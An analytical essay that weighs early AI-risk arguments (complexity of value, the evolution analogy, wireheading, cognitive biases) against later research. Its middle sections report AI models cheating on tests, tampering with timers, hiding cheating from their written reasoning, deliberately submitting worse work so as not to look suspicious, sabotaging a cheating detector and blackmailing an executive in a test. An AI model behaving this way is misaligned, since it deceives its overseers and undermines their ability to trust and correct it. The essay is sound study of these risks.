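Muehlhauser and Helm wanted stronger support than thought experiments about genies, so they turned to research on how people make choices. They began with evidence that people misreport their own reasons, as the shoppers did with the stockings. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some said they liked the woman's smile, though the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn.

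This research has held up well. In 2012 Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions, and 69% of the participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Muehlhauser and Helm also cited patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to one patient's right hemisphere, he got up and then explained that he wanted a drink. This evidence comes from only a few patients. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues studied two such patients and found them less divided than the standard account suggests, though this doesn't undermine the evidence that patients invented reasons for their actions.

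If people misreport their reasons, a programmer can't learn their values just by asking them for a rule. But people could still be following a simple rule without knowing it.

Muehlhauser and Helm reported that the brain assigns value in at least two ways. *Model-free* valuation favours actions that were rewarded before, while *model-based* valuation judges an action by its likely outcome. Someone who starts driving to work on a day off is acting on model-free valuation, when model-based valuation would have led them elsewhere. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that researchers might someday extract a more consistent set of preferences from the model-based system alone.

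Nobody has done so, and the model-based and habitual systems now look harder to separate. When Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave people clearer instructions for the standard experiment in 2020, the participants' choices looked almost entirely model-based. Some of what had looked like habit was probably confusion about the task. The distinction is still useful, but it was never strong evidence that values are complicated, because a complicated mechanism can compute something simple.

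The research on moral judgement has a mixed record. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that people make different moral judgements when they smell fresh bread or a faint bad odour, or when they feel clean. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the studies of disgust and found only a small effect, which disappeared when they allowed for unpublished results. In 2014 David Johnson and colleagues repeated two well-known experiments on cleanliness with much larger samples and found no effect.

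Their more basic point, that moral intuitions conflict, has held up. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but fewer would push a man in front of it to save the same five. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported this pattern in all 42 countries they compared. Neither a rule that counts only deaths nor a rule against ever causing a death can explain it. This is the best scientific evidence that human values are complex, because any short, consistent rule will contradict some judgements that many people make. It also means that a programmer who could copy those judgements perfectly would still have to decide what to do when they conflict.

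### Moral judgement without a rule

Language models learned to make moral judgements without anyone writing down the rules for them. In 2023 Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 actions that people had rated in earlier studies. The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model may have seen some of those studies in training. But in later work by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on new moral dilemmas slightly above that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist.

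Other studies found weaker agreement between models and people. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and that some changed their advice when the researchers reworded a question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant. Mohammad Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT's answers to surveys on values were closest to those of people in the United States and similar countries. So a model's judgements don't represent humanity as a whole, but they're far better than anything programmers managed to write by hand.

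Muehlhauser and Helm considered letting a machine learn ethics from examples and rejected it as unsafe. They told the story of an army that trained a network to find tanks in photographs but got one that detected the weather. In their version, the tanks appeared on sunny days. In Yudkowsky's version, in *Magical Categories* (2008), they appeared on cloudy ones, and he says he never found an original source. Even if the story is false, the danger is real, because a network can learn any pattern that happens to fit its examples. But a coincidental pattern is much less likely to hold across billions of pages than across a hundred photographs.

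They concluded that goal systems "must be explicit to be safe". A footnote quotes a better forecast that Good made in 1982. He imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and letting it form its own general theories. Pretraining does something close to this, though nobody chose the examples for that purpose.

### Barnett's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

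In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes removed a difficulty that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected. He distinguished the problem of finding a usable way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, about as reliably as an ordinary person can, from the problem of making an AI care about the difference. He thought GPT-4 came close to solving the first problem, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer, but he did not claim that it solved the second.

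Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that complexity matters because human values contain a lot of information, and developers have to get all of it into what the AI *wants*, which he considers much harder than getting it into what the AI *predicts*. In May 2024 he added a note making the same point to the essay about the burning building. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He was asking whether developers could get an explicit, usable standard.

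Part of the dispute is about how much a short instruction can achieve. One reader summarised Barnett's view as the claim that a program can now contain the line "call GPT and ask it what's good". The line is short, but it draws on an enormous amount of knowledge. A critic replied that a program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Other readers found this comparison unfair because a stranger would be too slow and know too little to check every decision, whereas a model can be part of the system making the decisions. Their objection seems right, but the system still has to act on the model's answers.

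### The original texts

The early texts support Yudkowsky's reply up to a point. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which tampers with their faces to do it. The AI would know that its programmers meant something else, but its goal would still be smiles. Pinker therefore missed the point in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) when he objected that a brilliant AI would not make "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He had a better objection, that people would hardly hand over control without testing the system first. Yudkowsky had already answered this in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He argued that an AI trained to value smiling faces would pass its tests while pleasing people was its only way to produce smiles, and fail once it had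 easier ways.

But the same writers clearly expected the standard itself to be hard to supply. Bostrom wrote that a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness must define it using mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers, because no programming language has a word for it. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that examples of smiles can't determine whether a microscopic model of a smiling face also counts. He wrote that novices think the difficulty is making an AI obey rather than follow its own desires, but that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". This is very close to the problem that Barnett says has become easier, and it is hard to reconcile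 with the idea that only getting an AI to care was ever supposed to be difficult.

The two sides are partly talking about different times in a machine's development. In the early arguments, programmers give an AI its goal while it is still too simple to understand people. By the time it understands them, it is already powerful and has reason to protect that goal, so the understanding comes too late to help. Language models learn about human values while they are still weak, and developers then train their character using instructions in ordinary English. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to get so good at language so early. Barnett is therefore right that the early writers should count this as good news, though Yudkowsky is also right that understanding human values doesn't make a machine care about them.

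In his page on complexity of value, Yudkowsky also suggests that a machine that gives good moral answers is more likely to have learned to say what makes its programmers trust it than to have found a simple core of morality. This is a poor explanation for the models of 2023, because they learned the answers by predicting text and were far too weak to carry out a long deception. It could become a better explanation for models that can tell when people are testing them.

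### Knowing values and acting on them

The claim that human values are complicated is *borne out*. Moral intuitions conflict in ways that no accepted rule explains, and the only machines that judge everyday moral cases well have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Evolution plausibly explains the complexity, but the claim would still be true if most of it came from culture.

The claim that values are hard to specify is *refuted* for everyday cases but *undecided* for a powerful machine that searches for whatever outcome scores highest. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used one model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others to imitate it. They then searched for answers that the imitators scored highly. At first the original model also gave these answers higher scores, but as the search went on, its scores fell while the imitators' kept rising. A model that agrees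 with people about ordinary cases might therefore misjudge the strange ones that a hard search finds.

Whether values are hard to instil in AI is still undecided. Models usually behave decently, and one reader of Barnett's essay argued that they already care about our preferences, though not robustly. But a model that can tell right from wrong may still act wrongly. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 leading models in situations like the one where an email assistant could blackmail an executive over an affair. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. Training may also produce goals other than the ones it rewards.

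The risk argument depends much more on this last claim than on the other two. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting a powerful AI to aim at any chosen goal. If he is right, developers would face most of that difficulty even if people wanted only a very large pile of diamonds from the future.

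## Evolution and brain reward as models of training

Early writers on AI risk based some of their expectations about training on two comparisons with living things. Evolution selected people for leaving offspring, yet people use contraception. If training works similarly, a machine may end up wanting something other than what training rewarded. The second comparison is with a rat that has an electrode in the right part of its brain and presses a lever repeatedly to stimulate itself. A machine may want the reward itself if training works like the electrode.

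### Taste buds and screwdrivers

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky starts with the human taste for sugar and fat. This taste once led people to scarce calories, but now leads them to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could find. He remarks that nobody deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

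The title comes from a sentence by Tooby and Cosmides, which LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes more fully. They reasoned that selection can't adjust an individual's behaviour to its present situation. It can only make inherited traits more or less common according to their past effects on reproduction. If taste buds adjusted to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious.

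Yudkowsky compares a taste bud to a screwdriver. A designer made the Phillips screwdriver to turn screws, but it won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Similarly, taste buds exist because generations of ancestors who liked sugar had children, but nothing in a taste bud refers to children.

The biological claim is *borne out*. But people's surroundings have changed very recently. Reliable contraception has existed for only a few generations, and if the desire for a large family is partly inherited, selection will make it more common. The mismatch may be largest just after a change, before selection has had time to respond.

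### The prediction about trained AI

Evan Hubinger and colleagues turned the point into a general account of machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well. The network it finds may itself search through possible plans for one that achieves some goal, and that goal may differ from what training scored. They called the problem of making the two match *inner alignment*, and their main example of a mismatch was human evolution.

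They also imagined a cleaning robot whose training rewards a clean floor, but which comes to value sweeping up dust because sweeping gets the same result during training. If it later gets the chance to tip the dust back onto the floor, it will, so that it can sweep again. In the case that worried them most, a network understands what its training rewards and behaves well only until it can safely stop.

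Yudkowsky and Soares made the evolution analogy central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an outside observer of early humans might have guessed that we would like rich, fatty food, but not that we would invent sucralose, which tastes like sugar and provides almost no energy. They predict that a superhuman AI will also want strange things only loosely related to its training, and that very few of those things would leave room for people.

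Human evolution shows that strong selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things. But a single case is weak evidence of how often this will happen in machines, which depends on how closely training resembles evolution.

### Two ways to match the parts

The analogy can be drawn in at least two ways, because both evolution and learning within a lifetime shape people. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a fast inner learner, which may go wrong, and a slow outer process that shapes it and is judged by something as definite as death or reproduction.

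| In living things | If training resembles evolution | If training resembles one lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection for offspring | The training signal | Developers' choice of which designs to keep |
| The genome | The weights | The network's layout and learning rule |
| Brain connections that learning changes | What the model works out during a task | The weights |
| Reward signals in the brain | No clear equivalent | The training signal |
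| Learning lost at death | Reasoning lost when a conversation ends | Weights lost when developers start a new model from scratch |

Hubinger and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, mostly use the middle column. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued for the last column in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution could change only the genome, which builds a learner. Each generation of animals then learned over billions of steps and lost the results when it died. Training, by contrast, changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour. Pope was mainly arguing against the idea that AI abilities would jump as human abilities did, but his point also applies to goals.

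He had applied it to ice cream a month earlier. He argued that people like ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them, and that nobody learned what to eat in the ancestral world and then moved to the modern one. On this view, developers should avoid rewarding things they don't want, which is much easier for them than it was for evolution because they can choose the rewards and watch the results.

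This is a strong objection to treating the weights as a genome, but it gives less reason to think that training will produce the goals developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two older experiments in which training behaviour directly also produced the wrong goals. One program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but had partly learned to recognise which hospital took them. In both cases training acted directly on the weights, and the mistake persisted because it did not hurt performance on the training examples.

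Other replies dispute Pope's biology. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls his account misleading about evolutionary history. Young songbirds and whales learn songs from their elders, so not everything an animal learns dies with it. This objection matters more for his explanation of the human jump in ability than for the question of goals. A reply more relevant to goals is that present models reason at length and try out plans during a task. The more a model works out during the task, the more its weights resemble a learner's genome, and the more the table's middle column applies.

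Pope can point to some encouraging evidence. In 2026 researchers at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and its behaviour improved on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien repeated the main result in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) with an open model of about 20 billion weights, which also became harder to push into a bad character. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or those models had less room to improve.

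### One equation for birds and language models

Whatever the right matching, selection in evolution and reinforcement learning share some mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation, the biologists' formula for selection, from the way training changes a model's answers. If each answer shows a fixed amount of a trait, then

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *s*).

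Here *s* is how much of the trait an answer shows, and *w* is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers that show more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user (*s* = 1) and half don't (*s* = 0), and a training step multiplies the probability of the first group by 1.1 and of the second by 0.9. The covariance is the average of *w* × *s* minus the product of their averages:

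0.55 − (1 × 0.5) = 0.05.

The share of answers that agree with the user therefore rises from 50% to 55%. The equation doesn't show why those answers gained probability. Agreeable answers may happen to score better even if the reward has nothing to do with agreement.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, no better than chance with four options, the model did not learn to follow them. On average, the equation's predicted change was within 0.033 of the measured change.

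The equation can't predict where training will end up, because using it requires knowing how each training step changed the probabilities. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for finding which training pressures make a trait more common. The experiment still weakens Pope's reassurance, because traits that merely accompany success can spread even when training acts directly on behaviour and the reward is exactly what the developers intended. Dmitry Belyaev found something similar when he bred foxes only for tameness and within a few generations got foxes with floppy ears and spotted coats.

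### The rats and the wireheading argument

The second comparison began with an accidental discovery by James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal. While stimulating rats' brains through implanted electrodes, they noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current. In 1954 they reported an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send a brief pulse to their own brains. With electrodes in certain areas, particularly the septal area near the middle of the brain, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and stopped soon after the experimenters turned off the current.

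In later experiments, some rats pressed a lever for brain stimulation thousands of times an hour until they were exhausted. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the stimulation and starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area still ate enough, so the effect depends on where the electrode is.

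The term *wireheading* comes from these electrodes and now refers to an agent taking direct control of its own reward signal. According to the argument, a machine trained by reward comes to pursue reward. Because that reward is a number in a computer, a clever enough machine will find a quicker way to increase it than doing useful work, either by changing the number or by controlling whoever sets it. Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* that such a machine, rather than sitting idle like a drugged person, might use all the resources it could get to protect its reward from interruption, including interruption by people.

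The findings about rats are *borne out*, since many laboratories have repeated them. The doubtful step in the argument about machines is the first, and later brain research shows why.

### Dopamine as an error signal

Much of the brain's reward system relies on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys learning that a light meant fruit juice was coming. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the connection, the neurons fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice followed the light, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

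So the neurons were not simply reporting reward. They were reporting a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward that came and the reward the animal expected. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the monkey at first expects 0, and each trial moves its expectation a fifth of the way towards what happened:

| Trial | Expected | Received | Error | New expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
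| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

By the twenty-first trial, the juice is unchanged but produces almost no error. If the experimenter now withholds it, the error is 0 − 0.99 = −0.99.

Now suppose an electrode produces an error of 1 at every press, whatever the rat expects. Its expectation rises by 0.2 each time and never levels off. After 20 presses the lever has a learned value of 4, four times that of the juice. David Redish used this idea in 2004 to model addiction to drugs such as cocaine, which raise dopamine directly. It may also explain much of what the rats did. On this account, each press strengthens the habit of pressing, even if the rat doesn't want a signal in its brain or know that it has one.

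Neuroscientists still argue about the details. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported dopamine responses that better fitted another theory, in which dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding. Neither theory equates dopamine with pleasure. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still show signs of enjoying sugar, though they won't go and get it.

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a similar error. The model writes several answers to a question, and training compares each answer's score with the average. If two answers out of eight pass a test, the average is 0.25, so training makes the passing answers more likely, in proportion to 0.75, and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to 0.25. If all eight pass, nothing changes. In both brains and language models, the signal changes the learner, which is different from being something the learner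 pursues.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner used this difference to challenge the wireheading argument. He argued that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came before it. If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns that it could press the button itself, it still has no reason to, since thoughts about the button have never led to reward. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons instead of rubbish.

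Turner thought people behave in much the same way. Most of us know that certain drugs would be extremely rewarding, but we don't try them, partly because we care about things they would make us neglect. He also used the evolution analogy against the wireheading argument. Evolution selected for offspring but produced people who care about other things too, so selecting for reward need not produce machines that care only about reward. The two comparisons therefore partly undermine each other, even though both seemed to support the same fear.

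Critics replied that Turner was describing simple learners. A machine that plans by predicting how much reward each plan will bring does aim at reward, and people plan this way at least sometimes. Turner himself had pointed out a second weakness. If training covers thousands of different tasks, the habit of working out what will score well is useful in all of them, even though other useful habits vary from task to task.

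Language models exposed a third weakness, Turner's 2022 assumption that a machine would learn what reward was only after it had formed other goals. Pretraining text contains many discussions of reward, graders and AI that games them, so a language model can reason about its grader from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning. By late 2025 Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than he had before. He still expected that ordinary training would not produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

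### Cheating in large training runs

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training by a route the designers did not intend. By 2025 it was common in leading models. METR reported that June that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, but in less than 1% of attempts at a broader set. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it changed the timer so that the program seemed fast. METR later asked the model ten times whether this was what the user would have wanted, and it answered no every time, so it had not misunderstood the task.

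The problem continued in 2026. Højmark and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model in one of its standard test setups, and that it hid code in its practice submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. They also cite a case where Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a slightly worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

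Most of this cheating doesn't settle the argument about wireheading, since changing a timer or hard-coding a test's answers is still a way to produce something that will be accepted as a solution. Turner distinguishes such cheating from tampering with the reward itself. Researchers at Anthropic tested for tampering in 2024 by training models on a series of tasks that progressed from easily discovered tricks, such as flattery, to more sophisticated and blatant cheating. The models then had a chance to edit the code that calculated their reward, and did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

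### From cheating to sabotage

The best test of the wider effects is a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to cheat also began to sabotage other work. The researchers taught a pretrained model about some ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they chose because a model could cheat at them. One trick was to return an object that tests as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.

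Nobody rewarded the model for anything worse than cheating, but as it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of attempts. The study shows that rewards in a real training system can affect behavior far beyond what they reward, as training on insecure code did in earlier experiments. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had made cheating easy for the model to discover.

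The most informative result came from giving the model permission to cheat. It cheated just as much and earned the same rewards, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The idea that models come to want their reward can't explain this by itself, because the reward didn't change. Turner's account can, since the same reward strengthened different thoughts, those of a model breaking the rules in one case and those of a model doing as it was told in the other.

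### A penalty on the model's reasoning

One remedy is to penalise a model when its written reasoning shows that it plans to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the company's products, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well as the answer. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of cheating not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

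If the 26% applies to the number of cheats, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end. Cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 112 to about 459, while those mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the rise in unmentioned cheats. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

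The model need not have intended to hide anything. Cheating still raised scores and mentioning it lowered them, so training made cheating without mentioning it more common. The Price equation would describe the change in these two traits as it would for any other pair. Models can also learn to cheat without mentioning it when there is no penalty for mentioning it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that models trained on questions with a planted route to undeserved reward used it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the setups mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

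### Models that follow the grader

Testing whether a model seeks its grader's approval requires separating what the grader rewards from what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing a model's beliefs. They had a language model write two sets of fake articles, memos and transcripts, thousands in all, and trained one copy of the model on each set. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task whatever the consequences, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.

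Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish. A version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became much more sensitive to the grader during training. The researchers also tested conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership over coding style, without involving the grader, and the model's preferences changed much less in those tests.

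In another test, they compared an open OpenAI model with a copy that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average shift towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred rose from 33 percentage points to 86. In the same comparison with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from only 2 points to 15. The o3 versions had also received no safety training, and the increase was smaller or unclear on some of the programming tests. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader, but not that every released model does.

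### What each view explains

Pope's view that developers mostly get what they reward fits the experiments on beneficial traits. It also fits ordinary cheating, since the graders gave high scores for it. It explains sabotage that no grader rewarded less well. The evolution analogy allows for such side effects but doesn't predict which ones will occur. People who thought about the stories in the pretraining text, where cheats are often villains, had a better chance of predicting them.

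The analogy with evolution also fails for o3. Our ancestors could not have wanted to spread their genes, because they did not know genes existed. But a language model has read about graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so it can come to pursue nearly what training selects for. The wireheading argument fits this result best, and Turner's original forecast fits it worst. Turner's account of how reward works still explains why the tendency grew gradually, and why giving a model permission to cheat changed its character without changing its rewards.

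The claim that training can produce unintended goals is *borne out*. Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger prediction, that a superhuman AI's goals will almost certainly be strange and incompatible with human survival, is *undecided*. The claim that a machine trained by reward must come to want reward is *refuted* as a general rule. Whether much more reinforcement learning will make reward a model's main goal is *undecided*.

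The risk argument requires only one of these routes to produce a bad goal, but each would give developers a different problem. If a model has picked up a stray goal, it might reveal that goal whenever it has the chance, and developers could try to train it away. A model whose goal is its grader's approval will behave better wherever developers test it, so they could easily conclude that the training had worked when it hadn't.

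## Human thinking errors and why they mattered to the argument

Yudkowsky thought people were likely to mislead themselves about AI because human judgement goes wrong in predictable ways. He took the idea that these errors are predictable from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who founded the *heuristics and biases* research programme in the early 1970s. He used it to explain why so few people worried about AI and to argue that a designed mind could think more clearly than an evolved one.

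### Linda and the wheel of fortune

A heuristic is a quick way to reach a judgement. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", but showed that they produce systematic errors, or biases.

The conjunction error is rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer.

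That answer must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 50 out of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and 40 of those are feminists, there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 4% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. The students seem to have judged how closely Linda resembled each description instead of how probable it was.

Some psychologists replied that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday English, so the students may just have picked the better story. But people also make the error when the question doesn't use that word. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and let 125 students bet real money on which sequence would turn up in 20 rolls. 65% of them preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter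 one loses.

Training and wording both affect how often people make this error. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error about Linda. In another test, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100.

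Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just considered. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% from people who had seen the number 10, and 45% from people who had seen 65. The starting number can also come from a person's own arithmetic. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median answer of 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512, apparently because their first few steps produced a smaller result.

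### Why people might ignore a real danger

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied research on thinking errors to dangers that could wipe out humanity. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember examples, and nobody can remember an extinction. He cited research finding that people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have seen as the worst that could happen.

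Concern also grows very little with the size of a disaster. When researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People also tend to judge both the usefulness and the danger of a technology by one general feeling about it. Yudkowsky had done this himself. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt "not the least anxiety" about it.

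Yudkowsky's last example was the bystander effect. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came into a room from under a door. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but groups of three reported it only 38% of the time. If each member of a group had behaved like a person alone, somebody would have reported the smoke 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Each person apparently looked at the others, saw that they were calm, and decided nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky thought people might be ignoring threats to humanity for the same reason.

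### The replication record

Since 2008, psychologists have repeated many well-known experiments with larger samples, and a good number have failed to replicate. The two central findings here have held up well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Their four anchoring questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, produced the expected result in every sample. The effects were larger than in the original study, at 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations compared with 0.93. The same project found no effect for two newer claims, that glimpses of a flag or of money change people's political views, so its methods did not confirm every effect tested.

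However, people may have taken these anchors as hints. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price. The price had no reliable effect on what participants later thought the wine was worth.

Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar, Gilad Feldman and colleagues published their plan in advance, then repeated a version of the Linda experiment with 1,032 people. They found the conjunction error again and saw no sign that ambiguous wording caused it. Participants did not make the error with a second character, James, so the error depends on the story.

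Other evidence in the 2008 chapter has a mixed record. In 2022 Emir Efendić and colleagues largely confirmed that people who learn that a technology is riskier also think it less beneficial. The chapter's first example of judging by ease of recall is that people wrongly think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. That example looks doubtful, because Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested more letters in 1998, in German, and found that ease of recall did not predict people's estimates.

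The chapter also cited evidence that balanced arguments about gun control push opponents further apart. But in 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported that in large experiments on gun control and two other disputes, people generally moved a little towards whatever evidence they saw. The bystander effect has also turned out to be less general than it seemed. Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that somebody intervened in 91% of them, and that intervention was more likely when more people were present. However, a street fight is an obvious emergency, whereas the early warnings about AI were more ambiguous, like the smoke in the classic bystander experiment.

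Yudkowsky noted that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about extinction. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber did some in 2019, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Only about a quarter thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. That rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people don't automatically grasp how much is at stake, but it doesn't show that they underestimate the probability of extinction.

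### The same biases can inflate fear

Some of the chapter's evidence suggests that people worry too much about rare and dramatic dangers. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, people greatly overestimated rare causes of death. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which killed about 16 times as many, and their errors closely matched the selective reporting in newspapers. Although nobody remembers an extinction, millions of people remember *The Terminator*, and Yudkowsky complained that journalists treated the film almost as a historical example. This could make the danger seem more likely as easily as it could make it seem silly.

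Vivid detail can mislead in the same direction. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The typical answer was 0.14%. Other forecasters, asked for the probability of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, typically said 0.47%. A detailed story of how an AI takes over could likewise seem more probable to readers than it is.

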